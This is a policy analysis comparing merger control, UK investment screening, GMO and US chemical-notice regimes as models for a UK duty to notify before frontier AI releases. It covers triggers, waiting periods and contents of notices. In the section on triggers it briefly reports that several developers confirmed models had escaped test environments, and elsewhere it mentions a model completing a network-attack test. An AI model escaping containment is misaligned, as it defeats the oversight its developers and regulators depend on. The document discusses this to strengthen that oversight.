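Altice, an international telecoms group, bought the Portuguese operator PT Portugal, which required the Commission's clearance. The Commission found that Altice had been able to steer PT Portugal's commercial decisions before clearance, and in some cases had done so, even before formally notifying the deal. Altice had also received sensitive information about the business, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

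In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify a deal in time and another €62.25 million for breaking the standstill. The EU's General Court reduced the total from €124.5 million to €118.28 million in September 2021, according to ECO News' *EU Court of Justice dismisses Altice Europe’s action against Brussels* (2021). On 9 November 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could impose both fines, but cut the one for failure to notify by another €3.1 million, according to White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A*. Altice was left with about €115 million to pay.

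The Commission had cleared the merger in 2015, subject to conditions, so the fines punished Altice for acting early, whether or not the deal harmed competition. A standstill needs fines of this kind, because otherwise companies would gamble on winning clearance later. The case also shows that a company can break a standstill well before the official completion date. In AI, the comparable step would be giving selected customers a new model while the authority is still testing it, and a law would have to specify whether that counts as release.

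The final judgment came more than eight years after the Commission cleared the deal. A large fine can discourage other companies from acting early, but it comes too late to affect the release that prompted it.

### How far a model release resembles a merger

Merger control supports the basic case for notice before a release. In both settings, the company knows its plans long before the authority does, chooses the date and may take steps that are hard to reverse, while the authority needs time to find the few cases that matter. According to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026), the CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025, investigated 39 in a first phase and 4 in a second, and blocked one. A duty that covers many cases can therefore still be light for most companies, provided the authority can clear harmless cases quickly.

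That filtering would be harder with models. Reviewers can often clear a merger from documents, for example because the two companies sell different products to different customers. A developer's documents can show how it trained a model and which tests it ran, but not how the model would behave in a new test. A complete notice for a model would therefore have to include working access as well as a form, so that the authority's deadline started only once its testers could begin work.

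The main facts in a merger notice also usually stay the same during the review, whereas a developer may replace a model during testing, as OpenAI did during METR's ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or improve it soon afterwards, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Merger law partly addresses such changes. Clearances can expire, authorities can reject misleading notices, and technology firms may have to report successive deals separately. But these rules deal with occasional changes, and developers improve models continuously. Restarting the clock after every change could keep a model under review indefinitely, while ignoring changes would let a developer submit a weak version and release a stronger one.

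Merger review is also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Merging companies expect to spend months on contracts, finance and shareholder votes, so a review of several months often overlaps with work they would do anyway. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026. An authority that copied the five-week period the EU allows for a first look at a merger would have had two reviews of the company open at once, and one that took as long as the CMA's 2025/26 average of 86 working days might still have been testing the first model when the company was ready to replace it.

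Mergers and model releases differ most in how an authority could undo a mistake. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers is much easier than splitting a merged company, so the merger analogy is a weaker argument for a long standstill on such models than it first appears. But the speed of harm strengthens the case for a standstill, because an attacker could use a dangerous model on its first day, while a merged company usually needs time to raise prices.

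The CMA could order Meta to sell Giphy more than two years after buying it because Giphy could still be sold, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Orders to keep things as they are make the UK's voluntary merger regime workable, but such an order would achieve nothing after publication. A legislator using merger law as a guide for open-weight models would therefore have to follow the American and European approach, which requires notice and a wait before a deal is completed, rather than the UK's general approach of voluntary notice.

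Voluntary notice also depends on the authority being able to find out about cases itself. CMA staff reviewed 902 transactions in 2025/26, and much of the information they needed was public, because companies usually announce a deal before completing it and competitors complain. A model may stay secret until launch, and rivals know little about it. Developers would also object if an AI authority followed the CMA's practice of publishing a case page and inviting comments, since this would officially announce an unreleased product. The authority would probably have to keep notices confidential, and would then lose information from customers and competitors, who often tell the CMA what a company has left out.

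The duty on large technology firms is the closest model for a frontier AI regime. It covers a few named companies, makes them report before they act and gives the CMA five days to decide whether to look further. But the wait works only because the CMA can already halt the companies' integration and has staff who know how to judge a merger from a report. AISI has no power to halt a release, so after five days it could only ask the developer for more time.

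## The National Security and Investment Act: a UK notice duty run by ministers

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since 4 January 2022, lets ministers halt company takeovers. It requires buyers of certain businesses to notify the government before they take control, and a deal completed without approval is void. A foreign company must therefore notify ministers before it takes a large stake in a British start-up that trains AI models. But it can release a new model in Britain without notifying them, and AISI cannot halt the release.

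### Which deals ministers must hear about

The buyer must give notice when its share of a company's stock or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%, or when its votes let it pass or block company resolutions. The duty applies only if the company carries out specified activities in the UK in one of 17 listed sectors. These include artificial intelligence, computing hardware, data infrastructure, defence and synthetic biology, according to Lewis Silkin's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2023). The duty applies whatever the price, and the Act sets no minimum turnover.

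The duty to notify also applies regardless of nationality. It covers British buyers, and buyers of foreign companies that do the listed work in the UK. Ministers can demand information from people and companies abroad too, but only those with a UK connection, such as doing business in the UK.

American buyers were involved in 28% of the notifications the government accepted in 2025-26 (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *It's that time of the year again*, for the law firm Linklaters). US companies therefore routinely submit to a British security review, but this is only modest evidence that AI developers would do the same, because a buyer that refuses loses the company it wants, while a developer can launch elsewhere and come to the UK later.

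The Act might already reach some transfers of AI models. It lets ministers review deals over assets as well as companies, and its examples of assets include software, source code and algorithms. A buyer gains control of an asset when it acquires a right that lets it use the asset. Read literally, this covers a business that licenses a model. But the compulsory notice covers only stakes in companies, and ministers could review each licence only if they reasonably suspected that it endangered national security. They could perhaps stop a developer selling its weights to a hostile buyer, but they could not review a public launch.

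### From the form to the decision

The buyer fills in a form with details that include the listed sectors the target works in, the size of the stake, and any notifications to other countries' investment screening regimes in the last 12 months. The government's Investment Security Unit then decides whether to accept the form. The unit can reject a form that breaks the rules or contains too little information for ministers to decide whether to look further, and it must give its reasons in writing.

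The first review lasts up to 30 working days from the day the government tells the buyer it has accepted the form. By the end, ministers must either tell the buyer they will take no further action or "call in" the deal for a full assessment. Section 23 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* allows the assessment to last 30 working days and then another 45, and ministers and the buyer can agree further extensions in writing. The assessment ends in clearance or in a final order, which can impose conditions on the deal, block it or unwind it.

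The table compares the legal limits with the median times in 2025-26. The medians come from Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes on the government's annual report.

| Stage | Limit in the Act | Median, 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a compulsory notice | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | 11 working days |
| First review | 30 working days | 29 working days |
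| Full assessment that ends in clearance | 30 working days, then 45, then any agreed extension | 47 working days |
| Full assessment that ends in a final order | The same | 90 working days |

A harmless deal therefore takes about 40 working days, or eight weeks. The clock stops whenever ministers formally demand information or call a witness, and the last two medians include those stopped days. For deals that ended in a final order, the median time from receipt of the form was 122 working days, compared with 99 on the statutory clock, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

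The Act does not treat silence as approval. Ministers must decide within 30 working days, but section 13 lists only three ways to approve a deal, and each requires a notification or an order. A buyer that went ahead on day 31 without hearing from them would take a serious risk. In EU merger control, a missed deadline clears the deal. This gap has had little practical effect, because ministers took every first-stage decision in 2025-26 on time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

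### Deals that ministers find for themselves

Ministers can also call in a deal that nobody notified, including one outside the 17 sectors. They must do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of it taking place. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer had a duty to notify and completed the deal without approval.

Such a deal is void, so in law the buyer doesn't own the shares it paid for and can't safely vote with them, sell them or borrow against them. Anyone materially affected can ask ministers to validate the deal afterwards, and ministers then have 30 working days from accepting the application to validate it or call it in. The buyer also risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals risk up to five years in prison, according to Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)*.

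In practice, the rule that unapproved deals are void has done more to enforce the duty than punishment has. The Investment Security Unit found 42 possible offences in 2025-26, down from 60 the year before. Ministers fined nobody and asked the companies for assurances that it wouldn't happen again. This may be reasonable if most of the cases were mistakes over small deals, but it leaves little evidence about how well fines would deter deliberate breaches.

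According to Clifford Chance, only five of the year's nine final orders arose from notified deals, and two arose from requests to validate deals after completion. At least four of the nine therefore concerned deals that had not gone through the ordinary notice procedure, although buyers had submitted more than 1,200 notices. Nine orders is a very small sample, but it suggests that a notice duty without a power to call in the deals it missed would have left out some of the riskiest.

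### A clock under pressure

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, 16% more than the year before. Of these, 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were requests for validation. It reviewed 1,220 and cleared 95.6% of them at the first stage. It called in the other 54, along with six deals that nobody had notified. Of the nine final orders, eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal.

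Macfarlanes' figures show how the system coped as the number of cases grew.

| Year | Notices reviewed | Share called in | Median working days to accept a compulsory notice | Median working days from acceptance to first decision | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 766 | 7.2% | 4 | 28 | 15 |
| 2023-24 | 847 | 4.4% | 6 | 29 | 5 |
| 2024-25 | 1,079 | 4.5% | 7 | 29 | 17 |
| 2025-26 | 1,220 | 4.4% | 11 | 29 | 9 |

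The number of reviews rose by 59% in three years. The stage with a legal deadline barely changed in length, but acceptance, which has no deadline, took almost three times as long. Michelmores' *National Security & Investment Act 2021* gives five working days as the expected time for acceptance, less than half the latest median. The annual report attributes the delay to the number of notifications, and poor paperwork doesn't seem to be the main cause. Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report* says the government rejected slightly under 3% of notices, mostly because buyers had withdrawn them or chosen the wrong category. In merger control, too, the talks before formal notice grew longer while the capped first phase held steady.

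Almost all the deals are harmless, but the median first decision still comes on day 29 of 30, so buyers cannot count on an early answer. Staff may be working through a queue or holding decisions until everyone in government has replied.

An AI regime would have far fewer cases. AISI tested a little over 30 models in its first two years, so a duty limited to frontier developers might produce a few dozen notices a year. But each would require days or weeks of testing. If the duty also covered every minor update, or every company that builds a product on someone else's model, it could easily create the same queue.

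### Too many filings and too few reasons

Lawyers complain most often that the Act catches too many harmless deals. The UK receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany's equivalent system, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Paolo Palmigiano of the law firm Taylor Wessing said in ICAEW's *In security we trust* that the law had created "a very big net to capture a very small number of fish". He said buyers file whenever they are in doubt because the penalty for a wrong guess is so severe, and that the Investment Security Unit won't give even informal guidance.

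The government initially forecast 1,000 to 1,800 notifications a year and about 100 call-ins, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*. Notifications have been within that range, but call-ins have averaged about 55 a year. The low rate of intervention doesn't prove that the notice duty covers too many deals, because the regime may have deterred some risky buyers, and nobody can count the deals that never happened.

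As more companies used AI in their ordinary work, the old definition of the AI sector risked covering businesses that had only bought a standard product. In July 2025 the government proposed to exclude "off-the-shelf" AI and to judge a system by its ability instead of its purpose, according to PLC Magazine's *National security and investment* (2025). After a consultation, it confirmed in March 2026 that it would concentrate on companies that create or modify AI systems. It also plans to exempt internal reorganisations and to add new sectors, including water, which would bring the total to 19. Ministers had not put the sector changes before Parliament by early September, and the government expects them to make little difference to the number of notifications.

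A second complaint is secrecy. The annual report doesn't explain why ministers called in particular deals, and Mondaq's *The Art Of Keeping Calm* describes key stages of a review as happening "in the dark", with little or no contact with the companies. The Act also never defines national security. MPs on the business committee asked for a definition, but the UK Government's *Government response to the Business and Trade Committee's submission* says one could cause ministers to miss risks, and that they already follow a "small garden, high fence" approach. That description fits the nine deals that received orders better than the 1,200 or so that had to wait.

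The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) sets out the government's position that the law requires it to announce final orders but nothing about individual deals before then. Much of this secrecy would suit AI developers, but testers would have to share their findings with the developer, which could not fix its model if it learned only that ministers were worried.

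Because a minister decides, the outcome also depends on politics. In RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie describes screening since 2024 as caught between protecting strategic interests and attracting investment. In July 2026 the government moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the enlarged business department, according to Mondaq's *Company Law And M&A* (2026), so the department that promotes investment now also screens it. Ministers who try to attract AI companies while reviewing their models would face the same conflict. The business committee's plan for a separate AI regulator would reduce that conflict, but the decision would no longer be made by someone who answers directly to Parliament.

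### What would carry over to a model release

The two-stage review would transfer well to frontier AI. Every developer would wait through a short first review, and only the few models that worried officials would face a longer one. But the UK figures support setting a deadline for accepting the notice, which the Act lacks. A drafter who wanted silence to count as clearance would also have to add that rule. It would protect developers from an understaffed authority, but a dangerous model could then be released because a tester was ill or a form went unread.

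The power to set conditions would also be useful, because ministers would not have to choose between clearance and a ban. Past orders have required government observers on company boards and security vetting for managers. For a model, ministers might require the developer to release it only to vetted customers at first, or to keep a particular safeguard switched on.

A call-in power would help when a developer failed to notify, or decided that its new version was only an update. It would be easiest to use after a public launch, which officials would notice, and hardest after a quiet release to a few customers. But even a prompt call-in would come after the model was in use, and investment cases move slowly. In November 2023, ministers called in the completed purchase of an 80.2% stake in the chip company FTDI, and a year later they ordered the buyer to sell. The buyer lost in the High Court,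 and a new owner received conditional approval only on 1 July 2026, according to BCLP's *UK investment screening*. The shares could still be sold after that delay, but most AI models would be obsolete by then.

The Act's voidness rule would not carry over to model releases. It works on takeovers because the buyer needs the law to recognise its ownership, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can run them even if the release is legally void. For a model on the developer's own servers, Parliament could make customers' contracts unenforceable, but this would mostly hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and it would not undo what they had already done with the model. A UK release rule would therefore have to rely on fines, criminal penalties and orders to withdraw the service. The government has reported no fines for the possible offences it found under the Act last year.

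The deal that ministers blocked in 2025-26 is a better guide for open weights. It was a joint venture that risked passing graphene technology with military uses to a Chinese company, and the concern was know-how and intellectual property, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). A court can return shares to a seller but can't take back know-how, so this kind of ban has to come before the transfer.

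## Genetically modified organisms and new chemicals: notice periods set by risk class

The National Security and Investment Act gives ministers the same 30 working days to first review every notified deal. Under British rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), the wait depends on how dangerous the work is and what the laboratory has done before. American rules on new chemicals give officials 90 days for a full review, a deadline they usually miss. The GMO and chemical rules both require a scientific authority to assess a hazard before an activity starts, which is more like testing an AI model than a merger review is.

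### How a laboratory works out its risk class

*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* cover work in Great Britain with GMOs kept behind physical, chemical or biological barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. Northern Ireland has its own version. Releasing or selling GMOs generally requires a separate consent under the Environmental Protection Act 1990.

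Work with micro-organisms falls into four classes, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) through class 2 (low) and class 3 (moderate) to class 4 (high). The laboratory determines the class itself. It first identifies the harmful properties of the organism, of the genetic material it plans to insert, and of the vector that carries this material in. It then sets a provisional level of risk, adjusts it for the kind of work and surroundings, and chooses suitable containment measures from tables in the regulations, which list the measures required at each of four containment levels. The most demanding measure chosen sets the containment level for the whole project, and the class has the same number. For example, a project that needs nine measures from level 2 and one that first becomes compulsory at level 3 is class 3.

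For work in class 2 or above, the laboratory must take advice from a genetic modification safety committee. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and ministers then jointly check the assessment and the class.

### How long each class waits

HSE has 10 working days to acknowledge a notice, and the waiting time runs from the acknowledgement. The table draws on the regulations and HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*. The last row covers modified plants and animals that pose a greater risk to people than unmodified ones.

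| Work | First time at the premises | Later work at the same premises | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Starts on acknowledgement of the notice for the premises | No notice | No |
| Class 2 | Starts after 45 days, or sooner if the authority agrees | Starts on acknowledgement | No |
| Classes 3 and 4 | Decision within 90 days | Decision within 45 days | Yes, in writing |
| Riskier plants and animals | Starts after 45 days, or sooner if the authority agrees | The same | No |

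If a laboratory new to class 3 work sends its notice on 1 March 2027, HSE must acknowledge it by 15 March, and the decision is due by 13 June. A laboratory that already does class 3 work and has kept to the conditions of its existing consents would have its decision by 29 April.

A large proportion of contained work is class 1, according to HSE. Once a laboratory has notified its premises, it can start further class 1 projects without telling the regulator, which leaves officials more time for work in the higher classes.

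The 45- and 90-day periods are weak evidence of how long scientists need to assess a hazard. HSE's *Do I need to pay a fee?* explains that no class 3 or 4 consent can be granted in less than 30 days, because the public has that long to comment. Part of the wait is therefore for public consultation, which would be hard to hold for an unreleased AI model.

### Questions, changes and the power to stop work

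If HSE asks for more information, the decision period pauses until it has received all of it. If the class 3 laboratory took three weeks to reply, its decision date would move from 13 June to 4 July.

Class 2 work can normally start after 45 days if the authority hasn't objected, but once HSE has asked for information, the laboratory needs written approval. If the work has already started, the laboratory must stop and do only what is necessary to store or destroy the organisms. A notice duty can therefore become a permission requirement in the few cases that worry officials.

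Laboratories must immediately report any change or new information that could significantly affect the risks. They have to submit a new notice only if the risk class changes, although HSE may tell them to delay other changes while it assesses them. This partly addresses AI companies' concern that constant updates would keep triggering new notices.

The authority can also suspend or end a project at any time, and an appeal does not lift the order in the meantime.

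### Ninety days' notice for a new chemical

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires officials to review new chemicals before they enter the market. Under section 5, a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical commercially, unless the chemical qualifies for an exemption with a shorter review. The notice must identify the chemical and describe its uses, expected volume, byproducts, disposal and the number of workers who will be exposed to it. The company must also submit the health and environmental test results it holds, but it generally doesn't have to run new tests first.

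EPA can extend the 90 days for good cause, up to a legal maximum of 180, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. The company can also agree with EPA to suspend the period, for example while it gathers more data. Chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kg a year or less can go through a 30-day review instead, unless they are PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals. Applications for this and similar exemptions make up more than half of companies' submissions each year.

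Since June 2016, Congress has required EPA to reach a risk finding on every new chemical that companies notify it about, without lengthening the review. Before then, EPA formally judged the risk of only about 20% of these chemicals and "dropped" the other 80% from review, so they could go on sale. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* describes the change as roughly a fivefold increase in workload.

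EPA rarely blocks a chemical outright. By April 2025 it had closed 2,267 notices under the new law. It cleared 34% without restrictions and 44% with restrictions, and kept 1% off the market, at least until the company had done more tests. Companies withdrew the other 21%. UK officials who screen takeovers also impose conditions far more often than bans.

### Why the EPA misses its deadline

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, a finding it repeated in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*. More recent figures cover only pending notices. According to the American Chemistry Council, 416 of 453 were past 90 days on 28 May 2026, and 307 had waited more than a year. This count exaggerates the typical delay, because quick reviews drop out of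 it and slow ones accumulate, but 307 reviews of over a year are still a serious backlog.

EPA's own caseload figures also suggest that reviews take longer than 90 days. EPA received 192 valid notices in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, it would have about 47 under review at any time if each review took 90 days, but on 1 April 2025 it had 427. In 136 of those cases EPA was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order, so it was not responsible for every delay.

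EPA mainly blames a lack of resources. Michal Freedhoff, then head of its chemical safety office, wrote at the end of 2024 that even the most robust plans would be useless without the resources to carry them out, according to Manufacturing Dive. EPA also has to redo assessments when companies send new information partway through. Of the 258 risk assessments it completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 were redone for this reason.

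GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that manufacturers complained about unclear requirements as well as delays. The industry lawyer Lynn Bergeson argues that EPA interprets the 2016 amendments "in demonstrably incorrect ways", according to Chemical Processing. GAO itself faulted the lack of a standard review process, according to E&E News' *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*. Like EPA, the American Chemistry Council describes the programme's funding as unsuited to the workload.

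EPA closed 402 notices in fiscal year 2019 but only 145 in 2023, under the same Act, so the 2016 amendments can't be the whole explanation. Over the same period, the number it cleared without restrictions fell from 267 to 20. These figures are consistent with both a staff shortage and a stricter reading of the law, which would make each review longer, so they can't distinguish between the two.

EPA's resources remain uncertain. Its workforce is about 20% smaller than under the Biden administration, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), though it has moved some research staff to the chemicals office to help with the backlog. The agency's authority to charge companies fees under TSCA lasts until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*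 (2026).

### What a deadline does to an understaffed authority

The American experience suggests that a statutory period is of little use without the staff to carry out the assessment. Before 2016, the EPA could keep up by leaving most chemicals without a formal finding. Once it had to judge all of them, a backlog formed. If developers submitted AI models faster than AISI could test them, a UK regime would also have to leave some without a finding or let a backlog build. Extra days of notice would not help much if the only team able to test a model's cyber abilities were busy with another model.

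Delay harms companies and may also reduce safety. In a survey by the manufacturers' association SOCMA (2026), more than 60% of respondents reported reviews of over a year, and 70% had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. The association was lobbying Congress for faster reviews, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer, so these shares may not represent the industry. GAO says delays could favour existing chemicals over potentially safer new ones. A backlog of AI models could similarly keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards.

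Pressure to meet a deadline can also weaken the assessment. EPA's inspector general received complaints that managers had pushed staff to focus on deadlines instead of risks. It found no evidence that EPA had made the 90-day deadline an explicit performance standard for employees. That finding leaves open whether managers applied the pressure informally.

Before setting any number of days, a UK legislator could reduce this problem by requiring few notices, as Britain does by leaving out most class 1 projects, or by funding the reviews through fees. HSE charges £1,074 for a class 2 notice, £1,163 for class 3 and £1,341 for class 4. Frontier developers could easily pay far more, but money would not immediately produce experienced testers.

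### Shorter waits for developers with a record

Britain's GMO rules probably shorten the wait for repeat work because HSE has already examined the building, the safety procedures and the people in charge. Some of what AISI needs from a developer changes as little between releases, including secure access, legal agreements and engineers who know how to help testers. A developer that has been through the process several times could therefore fairly get a shorter period for these preparations.

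The case for shortening the tests themselves is much weaker, because each model is new even if its developer has a good record. By the time Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, Anthropic had been giving AISI models since at least late 2024. If AISI had rewarded that record with a shorter testing window, it would have had less time with the model that most needed attention.

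A good record at one level of risk may also be weak evidence of how a laboratory will perform at the next. Under the regulations, premises already notified for class 3 or class 4 work qualify for a 45-day decision on new work in either class. Read literally, this lets a laboratory with only class 3 experience start its first class 4 project on the shorter timetable. HSE's fee table instead gives 90 days for a first class 4 activity. AI rules would do better to follow the fee table, so that a developer's first model at a new level of risk always gets the full waiting period.

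Shorter waits for experienced developers favour large companies, and a start-up might reasonably object to waiting longer than OpenAI. The GMO timetable limits the unfairness by also basing waits on risk. A newcomer must wait 45 days to start its first class 2 project, which is also the limit for an experienced laboratory's next class 3 project. Laboratories that breach their existing consents lose the shorter wait for class 3 and 4 work. An AI authority could likewise withdraw it from a developer that notified late or gave testers a weaker version than the one it released.

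### Hazards that only testing reveals

A laboratory can usually assign its work to a risk class before starting, because biologists already know much about the organism and the inserted genes. HSE wants much more detail about novel constructs, such as a modification that could let a virus infect new hosts. Surprises are common with frontier models. AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differed markedly, and Apollo Research could not design the experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6 in the days available.

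An authority could therefore give a new model only a provisional class when the notice arrived. It would have to rely on facts the developer already knew, such as the training compute, the previous model's abilities and whether the developer planned to publish the weights. Plans to publish matter because contained GMO work resembles internal deployment more than release. A laboratory can still destroy the organisms if the assessment proves wrong, but a developer can't recall published weights.

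Testing might show that a model belongs in a higher risk class than the one first assigned. Suppose a model gets a 15-day wait because it looks like a minor upgrade, and on day 10 testers find that it can break into a network that its predecessor could not. Under rules modelled on the GMO regulations, the developer would have to notify again in the higher class and wait for consent. The EPA, which does not sort new chemicals into risk classes beforehand, could extend the review or order more tests before sale. An AI law with fixed tiers and no power to reclassify the model, extend the wait or order more tests would leave testers only five days to investigate.

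## What should start the clock, and whether release must wait

A UK duty to notify needs a trigger that developers can recognise and a notice short enough to file promptly. It also needs rules on whether release must wait and on models that change between notice and release. Existing systems differ widely on these points.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides that notice is due | Length | Must the company wait? | What stops the clock | If the authority doesn't answer |
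|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary testing | Developer offers a model | Developer | Not fixed; up to 8 days in published cases | No | No clock | Release goes ahead |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Developer asks; NSA director decides what is covered | Up to 30 days | No | Nothing published | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | Training compute passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | Developer; the Commission can also designate | Notice due within 2 weeks of the trigger | No | No clock | Release goes ahead |
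| US mergers | Size of the deal | Companies | 30 days, often longer after a second request | Yes | Second request | Companies may close |
| EU mergers | Companies' turnover | Companies | 25 or 35 working days, then a longer phase | Yes | Missing information, if the companies are to blame | Merger counts as cleared |
| UK mergers by designated technology firms | Large enough stake, for £25 million or more | The firm | 5 working days | Yes | Clock starts only when the CMA accepts the report | Firm may go ahead |
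| National Security and Investment Act | Stake passes a set level in a listed sector | Buyer; ministers can call in other deals | 30 working days, then 75 or more | Yes | Formal demand for information or a witness | Buyer keeps waiting |
| GMO work, class 2, new premises | Risk class of the work | Laboratory | 45 days | Yes | Request for information | Work may start |
| GMO work, classes 3 and 4 | Risk class of the work | Laboratory | 90 days, or 45 for repeat work | Yes, until written consent | Request for information | Work can't start |
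| New chemicals in the US | Plan to make or import one | Company | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Yes | Agreement with the EPA | Company keeps waiting |

In nearly every case the company works out whether it must notify, usually from something it already knows, such as a price or a risk class. Several authorities can also take up cases that nobody notified. The biggest difference is that all the systems except the three for AI make the company wait before going ahead. The systems also differ on whether a company may go ahead if the regulator doesn't reply. The GMO rules allow this for low-risk work but require written consent for more dangerous work.

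### Which event should trigger notice

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run for a very large model. Its engineers start using the model on day 100, a test on day 120 shows that it can break into computer networks, and the developer releases it on day 150.

If planned training compute is the trigger, the authority learns of the model before day 0, about five months ahead of release. The figure is hard to dispute because the developer needed it to book the chips. But the developer may not know its launch date yet, and may abandon the run. A compute trigger also misses distilled models, and abilities that a model gains later from new tools. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would have ministers designate companies that supply computing power in the UK. These companies would report their total capacity and each large customer's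 share. Their reports could reveal a training run that a developer had not disclosed, but only if the run used computing power supplied in the UK.

If notice is due at the end of training, on day 90, there is already a model to test. But it is hard to decide when training has ended, because developers go on improving a model after the main run. OpenAI told METR that its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint was final only eight days before release. A company that wanted to delay its notice could describe each further round of improvement as training.

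Of the possible triggers, a dangerous test result comes closest to what the authority cares about. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026, would set developers' obligations according to what a system can do, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The EU's code also expects developers to have a framework that sets out triggers for evaluations before they release a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This trigger can catch a small but dangerous model. However, the developer chooses the test, its date and the pass mark, and MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds, according to SCL. A company could delay its notice by testing late, or avoid giving one by never running the test. A bad result is therefore better used to bring forward a notice that the developer would have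 to give anyway.

Starting the clock at first internal deployment, on day 100, would cover models that a company uses but never sells. This matters because harm can occur before release. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Commons business committee wants safeguards to apply during development for this reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). But legislators would have to define internal deployment, because engineers start trying out a model while it is still training. A British law would also be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only in its Californian offices.

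The last option counts back a set number of days from the planned release. It gives testers the date they need, and it covers distilled models as long as the duty doesn't depend on compute. But it misses models that stay inside the company and gives the authority no time to prepare. The American AI Security Act, which members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, uses release as its trigger. It would require developers to give the NSA access before a covered model's initial release, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

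Australia is considering a way to learn of models without relying on any of these events. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee there recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. These evaluators would probably hear of a new model long before a notice arrived. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic has offered outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment. But AISI would learn of a launch this way only if the evaluators were free to tell it. Piper Alderman reports that developers training abroad might meet the Australian requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, which could give AISI a role.

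### Why two notices

The authority cannot learn from any single event both that a model is coming and when it will be released. A notice at the start of training and a second before release would cover most of the gaps.

The early notice would use the EU's test, so a developer planning a large run would send the UK authority roughly what it already sends the EU. The authority could then see how many large models were in training and recruit or reassign testers. It would also know which company to ask about internal use. In the example, the early notice would arrive before day 0, and the second notice would fix the date of the tests.

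Each notice covers a case that the other misses. If a company trains a huge model and only ever uses it for its own research, the authority gets only the early notice. If the company then distils a smaller model from it, the smaller model's training compute may fall below the threshold, but the company must still give the second notice before selling it. For this to work, the duty to give the second notice should apply to any developer that has already given an early notice, and to any model that a developer or AISI judges to be at the frontier.

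Companies could object that two notices mean two chances to break the law by mistake. Parliament could punish a missed early notice lightly unless the developer concealed the run. It could also require the early notice only from developers that supply models in the UK or plan to. Otherwise companies with no British customers would have to report their training runs to a British authority, and few would comply.

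The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper of September 2024 argued that Parliament should leave thresholds, model access and reporting formats largely to regulators and expert bodies. That seems right for the compute threshold, which will soon be out of date. Leaving the duty itself to regulations is riskier, because ministers have been promising legislation for two years and could take another two to make the regulations.

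### What each notice should say

The early notice needs to include only the developer's name, a contact, the estimated training compute and the planned end date of the run. The developer could also say whether it expects to publish the weights, if it knows.

The second notice should contain what testers need in order to start:

- the expected date of the first release outside the company, and of general release if that comes later
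- the form of release: selected customers, the public or downloadable weights, and any tools that come with the model
- the checkpoint schedule: which version testers can have now, when the next is due and when the developer expects the final one
- a named engineer who can arrange access, and someone who can answer questions about training

A schedule of this kind would have told METR on its first day with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a second checkpoint was coming.

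The American bill would require more, including information about training and safety tests. Testers need much of that, but the developer could supply it with the model. A long form gives both sides more to argue about before the clock starts. In UK merger control in 2025/26, talks over draft notices took longer on average than the first phase of review.

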